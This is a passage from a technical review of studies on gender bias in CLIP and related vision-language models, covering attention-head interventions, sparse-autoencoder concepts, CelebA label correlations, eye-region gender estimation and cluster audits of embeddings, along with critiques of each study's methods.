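The gap in "nurse" labels fell from 38.8 points to 18.6. The model labelled 41 fewer women as nurses and 29 more as doctors, the correct label. Head 4 in layer 23 (L23H4) accounts for 87% of the reduction in V. But nearly half of the gap remains, and the model still mislabels seven in ten female doctors.

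### Were the heads picked to fit the test?

Yasser and colleagues set their two thresholds by trying 2,400 combinations. For each, they replaced the heads that passed and measured V and accuracy. They kept the combination with the lowest V that did not reduce accuracy. They chose it using the same photographs on which they reported the result, which they acknowledge is circular. They argue that the search only sets two numbers, while the choice of heads depends on similarities computed beforehand, and that replacing random heads had no comparable effect.

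The reply is only partly convincing because it compares the best of many candidate sets with the average of ten random draws, which favours the chosen set. The researchers could have avoided this problem by setting the thresholds on half of the photographs and testing on the other half. This selection could well explain part of the modest gain in accuracy, which is about two standard deviations above the control. The effect of L23H4 on doctors is too large to dismiss in the same way, and a separate study, described below, identified the same head using different images and a different method.

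### Errors that move elsewhere

The ablation improved accuracy for 11 of the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, reduced it for seven and left one unchanged. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors and 5.7 for soldiers, but fell by 5.4 for nurses. Most likely, the model had used gender as a clue to label female nurses correctly, and the ablation removed that clue.

Before the change, the model labelled 38.6% of female craftsmen as sellers, compared with 14.2% of male craftsmen. Afterwards, the share it labelled correctly rose from 31.6% to 41.1% for women but fell from 41.5% to 38.6% for men. Because the data include nearly four times as many men, this means about 15 more correct labels for women and 17 fewer for men. V fell from 0.279 to 0.220, which counts as an improvement, although the model now made slightly more mistakes in total and slightly favoured women.

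Yasser and colleagues present ablation as a way to find out what an attention head does and advise against using it as a repair. Removing a head that favours one group can leave the model favouring another. The head may also carry useful information. More generally, the 2025 paper *Pruning the Paradox* links CLIP's most informative heads both to better performance and to stronger bias.

The same procedure barely reduced the differences by age. Seven occupations showed significant age differences. The search found three heads, and replacing them lowered the overall V for age from 0.224 to 0.222. The biggest difference was among guards. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, and replacing the three heads did not change the figure for older guards. The researchers suggest that information about age is spread over more of the network, but they leave open whether their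 method is just worse at finding it.

There are reasons to doubt the method. FACET has only 29 older guards, so a single photograph can change the result by more than three percentage points. One of the three "age" heads was L23H4 again, and replacing all three lowered V for gender by 0.015, far more than it lowered V for age. The search mostly found gender, so it provides little evidence of where the encoder represents age.

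### Correcting heads instead of removing them

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) aims to repair the model with a method called Locate-Then-Correct. The method measures how much each head shifts the prediction towards the right occupation over a rival one, and notes which head contributes most for each image. It then compares the images the model got wrong with those it got right, and classes heads that feature more in the wrong answers as spurious and those that feature more in the right answers as useful. Unlike TextSpan, it doesn't require anyone to read lists of texts and decide what a head is for.

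The method replaces the output of the spurious heads with its average and strengthens the useful ones. For the strengthening, Yeo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for visual differences between two occupations and embedded the two descriptions. The difference between these embeddings, scaled to length 1, is a direction $u$. Each useful head's output $z$ becomes

$$z+\langle z,u\rangle\,u,$$

which doubles whatever part of it already points along $u$. (*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* describes a related method that sets the output of demographic "expert" heads to zero or swaps in a fixed prototype.)

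The test images came from GenderBias-VL, a set of artificially generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. Each occupation has a rival that mostly employs the other gender, such as pilot and flight attendant. The researchers used 25 occupations to find the heads and the other 152 for testing. Their bias score is the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over occupations. For the ViT-L/14 it came out as follows, in percentage points:

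| Change to the model | Ten most biased occupations | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 12.9 |
| Spurious heads averaged out | 43.7 | 10.7 |
| Useful heads strengthened | 24.8 | 10.3 |
| Both | 18.0 | 9.8 |
| Both, but on random heads | 35.3 | 14.6 |

The full method reduced the gap for the ten worst occupations by two thirds, but the average gap across all occupations by only a quarter. For the ten worst, strengthening the useful heads alone narrowed the gap by about 30 points. Averaging out the spurious heads, the only one of the two steps Yasser and colleagues tried, narrowed it by 11 points.

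The last row weakens the case that the result comes from finding the right heads. For the ten worst occupations, applying both steps to random heads worked better than averaging out the correct ones, and the same was true for the other two model sizes that Yeo and colleagues tested. This may be partly because the ten were chosen for having the largest gaps in the unchanged model, with only about 34 test images each, so almost any disturbance would tend to shrink those gaps. The average over all occupations is a fairer test, and on that measure the random version made the ViT-L/14 worse, while the correct heads helped. A method that adjusts the text embeddings as a whole and leaves the heads alone did slightly better still, at 9.2.

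The clearest example of a lopsided result is in law, where the model recognised legal secretaries of both genders well but recognised male lawyers far more often than female ones. Yeo and colleagues found the same pattern for chief executives and security guards, and larger gaps in general in occupations where most workers are men. They attribute this to the training data, although they compared the gaps with US employment statistics and did not count the training images. The FACET results don't fit the pattern neatly, because the largest gap there is for nurses, and the model labelled a fifth of male nurses as doctors. However, the tasks differ, since the FACET model chose from 42 labels instead of two.

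### What does the gender head respond to?

Locate-Then-Correct ranked L23H4 as the main gender head in the ViT-L/14. This appears to be the same model that Yasser and colleagues audited, because the descriptions of its heads match those that Gandelsman and colleagues published. Real photographs and generated pictures therefore led to the same head, which makes the finding hard to attribute to a quirk of FACET or of the threshold search.

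Mean ablation changes an attention head's output but not the image, so it shows that the output affects the label without showing which visual cue the head responds to. The head could be responding to a face, long hair, a necklace or the cut of a uniform, and any of these could produce the results for doctors.

The verbal descriptions don't settle what L23H4 responds to. According to TextSpan, it varies most along "Playful siblings", "A photo of a young person", "Image with three people", "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". It seems to be a head for people in general, which would explain why it also turned up in the search for age. A head that responded only to long hair could also get the label "A photo of a woman", because captions of pictures with long hair mention women more often. One of the other three heads that Yasser and colleagues selected has "A silver color" and "Play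 of light and shadow" among its top texts. Meister and colleagues found that colour differs between photographs of men and women, but replacing this head made no difference for doctors, so it may have been selected because the threshold was loose.

Yeo and colleagues tried to identify the cues more specifically by having a multimodal model caption the images, then computing how much each word contributed to the match between the caption and a group of heads. For the gender heads of the ViT-L/14, the top words included "male", "female", "his" and "her". In the smaller ViT-B/16 they also included "cheerful" and "smiling", and in the larger ViT-H/14 "suit" and "uniform". These are hints that expression and clothing play a part. However, the captioning instructions asked for the person's gender, so gender words were always available, while a hairstyle could show up only if the captioner mentioned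 it.

The useful heads responded to words such as "office", "desk", "laundry" and "stethoscope". Yeo and colleagues regard the stethoscope as a good way to tell doctors from nurses, but nurses use stethoscopes too, so strengthening that cue may partly replace one unreliable cue with another.

Yeo and colleagues also tested the heads they had found on the generated pictures by searching FairFace's portraits of real people with phrases such as "a photo of an evil person". Averaging out the gender heads lowered MaxSkew@1000 from 0.301 to 0.262 for ViT-L/14 and much further, from 0.313 to 0.168, for the smaller model. Portraits show little of a person's surroundings, so the ViT-L/14 heads must respond to something about the face, the hair or the clothes near it.

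Further experiments could separate the cues. Gandelsman and colleagues showed how to do this for backgrounds, using images of birds pasted onto land or water. Averaging out the heads that specialise in places raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. The best of five random choices of ten heads reached 57.7%, so part of the gain did not depend on picking the right heads. Doing the same for the FACET doctors would show how much the hospital setting contributes to the "nurse" label. To test the effect of hair, one could cover it in the photographs and measure how much the output of L23H4 changes. Neither study ran either of these experiments.

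## Hair, beards and glasses in face photographs

A tightly framed portrait leaves out most of the scene but still shows hair, beards, makeup and glasses. Researchers suspected early on that hair influenced gender classification. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues found that IBM's commercial gender classifier recognised 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. Other classifiers still did worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned women when the hair was cropped out, so the researchers concluded that hair length did not explain that gap.

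### Rewriting an embedding as concepts

A sparse autoencoder splits an embedding by content, whereas the attention-head studies split it by the part of the encoder that produced it. The autoencoder is a small network that needs only finished embeddings. It turns each embedding into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. Ideally, each number measures how strongly one recognisable concept is present.

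For an embedding $x$, the two steps are

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_j z_j\,d_j.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Entry $z_j$ is the strength of concept $j$, and the vector $d_j$ is that concept's direction in the embedding space. Training adjusts the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the directions $d_j$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$ so that the rebuilt embedding $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while most entries of $z$ are zero. Most entries can be kept at zero by penalising large ones, which tends to make all of them too small, or by keeping only the $k$ largest, which allows a plain portrait as many concepts as a photo of a crowded street.

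Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid both problems by using several values of $k$ at once. For each value $k_i$, the autoencoder rebuilds the embedding as $\hat{x}_i$ from its $k_i$ largest entries, and training minimises the weighted sum of the errors:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2.$$

The largest entries must therefore give a rough version of the embedding on their own, and the smaller ones add detail.

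The researchers trained the autoencoder on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of captioned web images. The version they used to study gender expands each embedding from 768 numbers to 6,144 and reconstructs the original almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.997. For a typical image, about 83% of the entries are zero, which leaves roughly 1,050 active, more than the original 768. The phrase "a few active concepts" therefore describes only the handful of large entries. The researchers think the small ones mostly help with reconstruction and carry little meaning.

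Each entry was named after the common caption word whose text embedding was closest to the entry's direction. A name counted as reliable if its cosine similarity was above 0.42 and at least twice the runner-up's, and if it passed several other checks. Only 140 of the 6,144 entries passed them all.

Once an entry has a name, we can strengthen its concept by adding a positive $\delta$ to $z_j$ and rebuilding the embedding. This gives $\hat{x}+\delta d_j$, which is the rebuilt embedding $\hat{x}$ shifted along the concept's direction $d_j$. A negative $\delta$ weakens the concept.

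### Turning up "bearded"

CelebA is a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Male", "Blond Hair" and "Eyeglasses". Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier to predict the gender label from CLIP embeddings of these photographs. It reached an F1 score of about 0.99, where 1 would mean that it found every woman and never labelled a man as a woman.

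They then compared how strongly six concepts were present in the photographs the classifier labelled female and in those it labelled male. "Bearded" was stronger in the male group, "blondes" was stronger in the female group, and "glasses" was modestly stronger in the male group. "Black", "hair" and "ginger" showed no comparable difference. To check that the classifier responds to "bearded", "blondes" and "glasses", the researchers increased each concept in one photograph of a woman and one of a man. Increasing "bearded" or "glasses" pushed the prediction towards "male", and increasing "blondes" pushed it towards "female".

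Two photographs are enough to establish the direction of the effect. A single-layer classifier computes a score $w\cdot x+a$, with fixed weights $w$ and a constant $a$, and converts it into a probability. Increasing concept $j$ by $\delta$ changes the score by $\delta\,(w\cdot d_j)$, which is the same for every photograph unless the program rescales the embedding afterwards. The change in probability varies between photographs, because it is smaller when the classifier is already almost certain, and the paper gives no averages. The paper suggests measuring the strength of each association by the level at which the probability flattens out, but $w\cdot d_j$ would be a more direct measure.

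The "bearded" direction may represent a male face as well as a beard, because almost everyone with a beard in the autoencoder's training pictures is a man. The CelebA photographs with the highest values for "bearded" do show beards, but they would do so whether or not the direction also included a male face.

The result is also weaker evidence about CLIP than it may seem, because the classifier learned from CelebA's labels which directions in CLIP's embeddings count as "male". If most people with glasses in CelebA are men, a classifier will learn to use glasses regardless of what CLIP associates with glasses.

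### Lipstick, makeup and youth in CelebA

Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, audited the labels themselves. These are some of the correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Labels | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Heavy makeup and lipstick | 0.80 |
| Lipstick and "Male" | −0.79 |
| Heavy makeup and "Male" | −0.67 |
| Necktie and "Male" | 0.33 |
| Lipstick and "Young" | 0.25 |
| Heavy makeup and "Young" | 0.24 |

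The lipstick label alone accounts for 62% of the variation in the gender label (the square of 0.79). Park and He also sorted 39 of the labels into seven bundles by how often they occur together. The largest bundle includes makeup, lipstick, earrings, blond hair, smiling, "Young" and "No Beard". The next largest includes "Male", eyeglasses, neckties, grey hair, a receding hairline, a double chin and several kinds of facial hair.

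The labels within each bundle are only loosely related. Youth, for example, is only weakly related to makeup, and their bundle holds together partly through other labels. Still, the gender imbalance between the bundles is extreme. When Park and He ignored the "Male" label and assigned each photograph to the bundle it fitted best, 21,030 photographs went to the bundle for ageing and facial hair, and only 255 of those (1.2%) showed women.

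Tests on CelebA therefore can't show whether a classifier links glasses to men, to age or to the formal portraits in which older male celebrities wear them. It is also hard to separate the effect of blond hair from that of makeup. Statistical adjustment helps little when some combinations barely exist, such as men with lipstick or older women with that bundle of features. CelebA's documentation also gives little detail on how annotators decided on the gender labels. If they labelled some people female because of lipstick, part of the correlation between lipstick and the female label comes from the labelling.

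### Only the eyes

In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested three of OpenAI's CLIP models on full faces and on crops of just the eye region, which show no beard, no lipstick and little hair. They used 11,299 frontal photographs from Adience, a collection of ordinary Flickr snapshots, in which 53% of the images show women.

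For each image they computed

$$s=I\cdot(T_{\text{male}}-T_{\text{female}}),$$

where $I$ is the image embedding and the two $T$s are text embeddings, each averaged over ten phrases such as "a photograph of a male eye". The model's answer is "male" if $s$ is above zero. For the crops, they averaged the embeddings of the left and right eyes.

They also tried two alternatives that learn from labelled photographs. One keeps the text comparison but moves the threshold from zero to the value that works best on the training photographs. The other ignores the texts and trains a linear classifier on the image embeddings. The percentages of men and women classified correctly were:

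| | ViT-B/16 men | ViT-B/16 women | ViT-L/14 men | ViT-L/14 women | ResNet-50 men | ResNet-50 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full face, text comparison | 95.1 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.7 |
| Eyes, text comparison | 97.7 | 49.8 | 98.8 | 54.9 | 99.0 | 33.9 |
| Eyes, moved threshold | 81.6 | 77.8 | 82.5 | 87.6 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| Eyes, trained classifier | 76.7 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 86.7 | 72.7 | 79.3 |

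With plain text comparison, the ViT-B/16 labelled half of the women as men. The embeddings of men's and women's eyes might be too alike for any classifier to tell apart, in which case moving the threshold would reduce errors on women only by adding errors on men. Alternatively, the embeddings might differ, but the text comparison might put the threshold in the wrong place.

Moving the threshold worked much better. The gap between men and women shrank from 48 points to 4, and overall accuracy rose from 72.4% to 79.7%. The trained classifier, which could use the whole embedding, reached 79.9%. So the text comparison already captures nearly all the gender information that a linear classifier can find in these embeddings, and the default to "male" comes from putting the threshold at zero.

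Eye crops also lack some of the information in full faces. The ViT-B/16's overall accuracy was about 22 points lower on eye crops than on full faces, and the new threshold recovered only 7 of those points. For the ViT-L/14, it recovered about half of the loss. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues attribute these results to a shifted boundary and a greater overlap between men's and women's scores, and their figures support both explanations. The shift explains nearly all of the imbalance, and the overlap explains half or more of the lost accuracy. Low resolution is not the main cause, since full faces shrunk to a quarter of their size still gave better results for women than full-size eye crops.

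The eye-region crops probably show less, so CLIP may not be the cause of the missing information either. On eye regions from Adience, the best classifier trained on CLIP features reached 86.2%, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier system, which did not use CLIP, although the studies may not have used exactly the same photographs.

However, a "shifted boundary" only describes where the women's scores ended up and doesn't explain why they moved. For an ideally trained model, the difference between the two scores would be

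$$\ln\frac{p(\text{male caption}\mid x)}{p(\text{male caption})}-\ln\frac{p(\text{female caption}\mid x)}{p(\text{female caption})},$$

which is zero when the image $x$ gives no hint of gender. Such a model would have no default, even if most of its training captions were about men. Either CLIP falls short of this ideal, or the women's eyes did contain something that counts as evidence for "male". Bare eyelids are a plausible candidate. If web pages that mention a woman's eye mostly show it with makeup, an eye without makeup makes the "male" caption more likely. The researchers could test this by comparing women with and without eye makeup, but they did not report such a comparison.

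Anyone who uses CLIP's text comparison to label the gender of partly hidden people should expect to count too many men, at least until they check the threshold on similar pictures.

### Workers without faces

Chatbot-style models also tend towards "male" when a picture reveals little. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL2.5. In each, an image encoder feeds a language model that writes the answer. The encoders differ between models, and the study examined them only as parts of these systems, so it did not test a stand-alone CLIP model.

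The artificially generated pictures showed faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations. When asked to describe the person, three of the four models almost always avoided mentioning gender. When asked to guess, all four called at least 88% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. Makeup artists were the only workers that all four mostly called female.

The researchers also compared the models' internal vectors for parts of the image with gendered words. In the middle layers, the vectors for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers were closer to the female words, even though the final answer was mostly "male". Adding a "female" direction to the middle layers of Qwen2-VL raised the share of female guesses from about 22% to 100% for three such occupations, while a random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

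As in the eye-region result, these models answered "male" more often than their internal information warranted. The mechanisms must differ, though, because these models lose the female signal in the late layers of the language model, whereas CLIP only compares two similarities after computing the embedding. Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the loss to the image encoder because it did not occur when they gave the model occupation names as text. That shows the loss is specific to images, but the way the language model handles images could still cause it.

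Clothing colour mattered too. In otherwise matching pictures, pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue ones, and a pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers.

A search system that uses the embeddings directly might not inherit the male default. In a small preliminary test, 70–80% of the nearest neighbours of the pictures of florists and preschool teachers were pictures of women. But the women in the comparison set were indoors and the men outdoors, so the pictures may have matched on setting rather than gender.

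### Are these cues spurious at all?

Beards and makeup are arguably relevant to whether a picture shows a man or a woman, unlike grass on a sports field, because they are part of how people present their gender.

This objection is largely right for the CelebA gender classifier and the eye-region benchmark, because both tasks are to predict perceived gender. Glasses are a harder case, since few people wear them to look like a man. The objection is much weaker when the task is to predict something other than gender.

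Hair colour is the most common example. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise blond hair from CLIP ViT-B/16 embeddings of CelebA and used an autoencoder to list the concepts it relied on. The result was consistent with the classifier using gender as a shortcut. This also fits the finding of Sarridis and colleagues that CLIP-style models typically do worst on blond men. (*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same task to test debiasing methods.)

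Studies of other CelebA classifiers show what such shortcuts may be. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mapped the image regions that affect a classifier's decisions and found that the map for blond hair resembled the map for "Male" more than the map for wavy hair did. Both hair labels are about equally correlated with "Male", so the difference probably comes from something that CelebA doesn't label. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) found that hair-colour decisions relied partly on a cue centred on the eyes, plausibly because of eye makeup, and partly on the background colour. Eye makeup may well be gender presentation, but it is no better evidence of hair colour than the background is.

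In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024), Hausladen, Knott and colleagues measured how closely CLIP matched artificial faces to words for social traits, while independently varying gender, age, race, expression, lighting and pose. Gender affected the matches although none of the text mentioned it. Lighting, which is not a form of gender presentation, affected them as much as age did.

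In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating the cues in this section. They generated 500 faces, edited one feature at a time, and had six chatbot-style models choose between pairs of words such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". Adding facial hair, makeup or glasses to the same face shifted the answers. Clothing style had the largest effect, though this may be overstated because those edits also changed the picture from a portrait to a full-body view. These shifts don't show that gender caused them, since a beard could make someone seem less trustworthy without the model treating the person as more male. Hair colour made almost no difference. The study did not measure CLIP embeddings, but the contrast with "blondes" in the CelebA classifier suggests that a cue can matter for recognising gender while hardly affecting other judgements.

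## Clusters of people in 29 CLIP models

Most of the tests so far began with a cue or an occupation that the researchers had chosen. In a cluster audit, a program groups the embeddings by closeness alone. The researchers then check whether the groups differ by gender and what else the pictures in each group have in common. This can reveal cues that nobody thought to list, such as watermarks.

### How a cluster audit works

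The auditor embeds a set of photographs and usually groups them with k-means. This algorithm places *k* centres in the embedding space, assigns each photograph to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its photographs, and repeats until nothing changes. In doing so it lowers the sum

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of photograph $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its cluster. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so photographs that CLIP treats as similar tend to end up together.

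The clusters follow whatever makes the photographs differ most, so they can miss gender even when it is easy to predict from the embeddings. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), for example, plots of the main directions of variation showed no clear pattern by patients' sex, age or race, but simple classifiers could still detect such attributes from the embeddings.

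The results also depend on the number of clusters, *k*. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that splitting generated faces into two clusters in CLIP's space separated them by gender, but finer clusters did not match age and race cleanly. In a mixed collection of photographs, two clusters might just as easily separate sport from everything else. A grouping that covers 2% of the pictures will rarely get its own cluster when *k* is 6, while a broad grouping may split into clusters too small to test when *k* is 100. It makes sense to try several values, as long as the auditor doesn't report only the one with the most gendered result.

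Next, the auditor compares each cluster's share of men and women with what chance would produce. The auditor keeps the clusters fixed, shuffles the gender labels among the photographs many times, and counts the men in each cluster after every shuffle. In the earlier example of 200 photographs, cluster A contains 80 men and 20 women. Shuffling would put 50 men there on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so chance can't explain the 80.

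With many clusters, one may look gendered by chance, and the test has to allow for that. The risk is greater if the clustering algorithm itself searches for differences between groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used such an algorithm on data about students whom a Dutch agency had scored for possible misuse of grants. The study set aside 20% of the data for testing and used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of clusters. The agency's algorithm had rated 50% of the students in one cluster as high-risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. That cluster also had the highest estimated share of students with a non-European migration background, although the clustering had not used this information.

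The auditor then looks at the pictures in a gendered cluster and names what they share. People notice objects and settings more readily than average colour or distance from the camera, both of which differ by gender in COCO. The auditor will probably name a cluster of snowy slopes "skiing" even if the white background is much of the reason the pictures were grouped together.

Finally, the auditor holds the named feature fixed by shuffling the gender labels again, but only among photographs that share it. If scene $f$ has $N_f$ photographs, $M_f$ of them of men, and $n_f$ of its photographs are in the cluster, the expected number of men in the cluster is

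$$\sum_f n_f\,\frac{M_f}{N_f}.$$

For the two imaginary models from the earlier example, this gives:

| | Men in cluster A | Expected, all labels shuffled | Expected, labels shuffled within scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene model | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Gender model | 80 | 50 | 60.8 |

The scene explains the whole imbalance in the scene model. In the gender model, it explains about a third, and the remaining excess of 19 men is about seven standard deviations above chance. The test controls only for the feature the auditor named, so other differences, such as pose, can remain. It also fails when the feature almost coincides with gender, as in CelebA's bundle for ageing and facial hair.

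### Five groups that all the models share

Ramos and colleagues clustered photographs in 29 CLIP models that differed in architecture, amount of training data and length of training. The photographs came from PHASE, an annotated part of Google's Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) annotated it in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*. The part that Ramos and colleagues used contains 4,614 images with people, labeled for gender, skin tone, age and ethnicity.

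The researchers ran k-means with *k* = 6 separately in each model. They matched clusters across models by finding the combinations of one cluster per model that shared the most photographs, and kept those that shared at least 100. This left five groups, which they named by hand: watermarked pictures, sports, music, walking and guitars. None of the names refers to gender. At this coarse level, the groups shared across models mostly reflect what is happening in the picture or whether it has a watermark.

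A photograph belonged to a group only if all 29 models put it in the matching cluster. If each model independently did so with a probability of 95%, the photograph would have only a 23% chance of qualifying. The groups therefore probably consist of the clearest examples and leave out borderline pictures, where the models may differ most.

Ramos and colleagues then measured bias inside each group. For men and women separately, they computed how often the correct caption was among the five closest to an image, a rate called recall@5. They divided the two rates by their sum to get $p_m$ and $p_w$, and computed

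$$d=p_m\ln(2p_m)+p_w\ln(2p_w).$$

The score is 0 if the model finds captions equally well for both genders, and it rises with the gap in either direction. It measures how evenly a model handles men and women within a group, not whether the group contains more of one gender, so it measures something different from steps three to five of a cluster audit.

They ranked the 29 models by this score on the whole dataset and again within each group. A Spearman correlation of 1 would mean that both rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated:

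| Group | Gender bias | *p*-value | Skin-tone bias | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | below 0.01 | 0.56 | below 0.01 |
| Sports | −0.01 | 0.95 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | 0.54 | – | – |

The ranking of models by gender bias clearly followed the overall ranking only for watermarked pictures. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars.

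### What an overall score hides

An overall score averages over groups, so opposite gaps in different groups can cancel out. Suppose a model finds the right caption for 70% of men and 50% of women with guitars, and for 50% of men and 70% of women in kitchens. If both settings are equally common for both genders, the overall rate is 60% for men and women and the overall bias score is 0, although the score within each setting is about 0.014. A large gap in a small group can also barely change the overall score when the dataset has thousands of other pictures.

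An incidental cue can also produce an overall gap instead of hiding one. If a model finds the right caption for 70% of the sports scenes and 50% of the indoor scenes in the same 200 photographs, regardless of gender, its overall rates are 66% for men and 54% for women, since 80% of the men but only 20% of the women are in sports scenes. The model has a positive gender bias score because sports captions are easier to match.

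Ramos and colleagues conclude that a model's bias depends on the photographs used to measure it. The result for guitars is a good reason to check subgroups, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. In a group of 100 photographs, 50 of them of women, one picture changes the women's recall by two percentage points. Such changes can reorder models that differ by only a few points, and this noise alone would push the correlations towards zero. The correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only 29 models. For music, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the true correlation could be as strong as the one for watermarked pictures.

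The group names don't explain the differences either, since the men and women with guitars may also differ in pose, lighting or caption style.

### Does the bias carry over to captions and answers?

Ramos and colleagues also tested whether bias in a CLIP encoder carries over to a larger system built on it. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy (60% to 65%) but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model, Phi-3, through a small network that converts image embeddings into a form the language model can use. They trained only this network, using the same data for all ten models.

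They then measured bias in two tasks, image captioning and answering questions about images. Some scores compared how well the systems did on different groups of people, and others measured how strongly the wording of captions or answers depended on the group. They correlated bias before this training with bias after it, which gave 28 correlations covering gender, skin tone and related attributes. The strongest was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system. None was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. When a CLIP model did better on one gender, the system built from it did not reliably do better on the same gender.

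With ten models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It rules out strong and consistent transfer, but not weaker or less consistent transfer.

The researchers argue that because the language model stays fixed, training pushes all the connecting networks towards the same kind of output, whichever CLIP model they started from. To test this, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of PHASE images in each model, then compared the resulting lists between models. The average similarity between lists was 0.940 for the original CLIP embeddings and 0.994 for the connecting networks' outputs.

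This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is high whenever both contain mostly large positive numbers. If the image similarities in two models average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the cosine similarity of their lists will be about 0.994 even if the lists are uncorrelated. Part of the rise could therefore come from all the images moving closer together. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them would separate the two possibilities.

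Bias does carry over when embeddings are used without retraining. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, compared associations in the embeddings with the results of searches that used the same embeddings. In one experiment, they measured whether a portrait was closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, and then how pleasant the 500 closest sentences were. Across 114 such analyses, the average correlation was 0.83. Much of this correlation is expected, because both measures come from the same cosine similarities. The correlations also compare images or texts within one model, while Ramos and colleagues compared whole models. The two results are compatible, because a search engine that ranks pictures by their embeddings inherits the associations directly, whereas a captioning system goes through further training.

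### The nearest neighbours of a face

None of the five PHASE groups has a name that refers to gender, but the results differ for portraits. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied DataComp, a project for building training sets from web data. One of DataComp's standard filters keeps the image–text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scores as most similar. Hong and colleagues wanted to know whose pictures this filter removes, but the web images had no gender labels.

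As a reference, they embedded portraits of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database who had reported their own gender and race. A plot of the embeddings showed clear clusters by gender and race, but each combination of gender and race contained several separate clusters. This matters for methods that represent a group by its average embedding. For example, if long-haired and short-haired women form two distant clusters, their average may fall in an empty region between them, and some women may be closer to the men's average.

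Hong and colleagues therefore used nearest neighbours. For each new face, they found the seven closest reference portraits and assigned the gender that most of them had. This method gave the correct gender for all 160 held-out portraits. With five neighbours, it gave the correct race for 90.6% of the portraits, but for only 65.0% of the portraits of Latina women.

A perfect score on 160 portraits is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2%. The researchers chose the number of neighbours by testing on held-out portraits, which may slightly inflate the score. More importantly, the result doesn't show where the gender information comes from, since even these plain, standardised portraits include hair and beards.

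Web photographs were harder to label. The researchers applied the method to about 11,000 images in which Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, had found exactly one face. They kept a label only if all seven neighbours had the same gender, which left 5,514 images, or about half. Of these labels, 95.4% matched Rekognition's. The researchers looked at the 254 disagreements and sided with the nearest-neighbour label more often than with Rekognition's.

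With these labels, the filter kept 28% of the images of men and 25% of those of women. The raw data already contained more men, so filtering slightly widened the imbalance. The gap is small, and both the filter and the labels come from CLIP, but Rekognition's labels gave a similar gap of 3.8 percentage points, so the finding doesn't depend on CLIP's labels.

Nearest-neighbour audits need the same control for setting, hair or clothing as cluster audits do. (Researchers also use clustering to check whether words still group by gender after someone has removed a gender direction from their embeddings.)

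### Groups that only one model forms

Clustering each model separately and matching the results by hand gets laborious. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, propose a direct comparison called SPEC, for Spectral Pairwise Embedding Comparison. For $n$ images, it puts the similarity of every pair in the first model into a table $K_1$ and the similarities in the second model into a table $K_2$. It then analyses the difference

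$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{n}(K_1-K_2).$$

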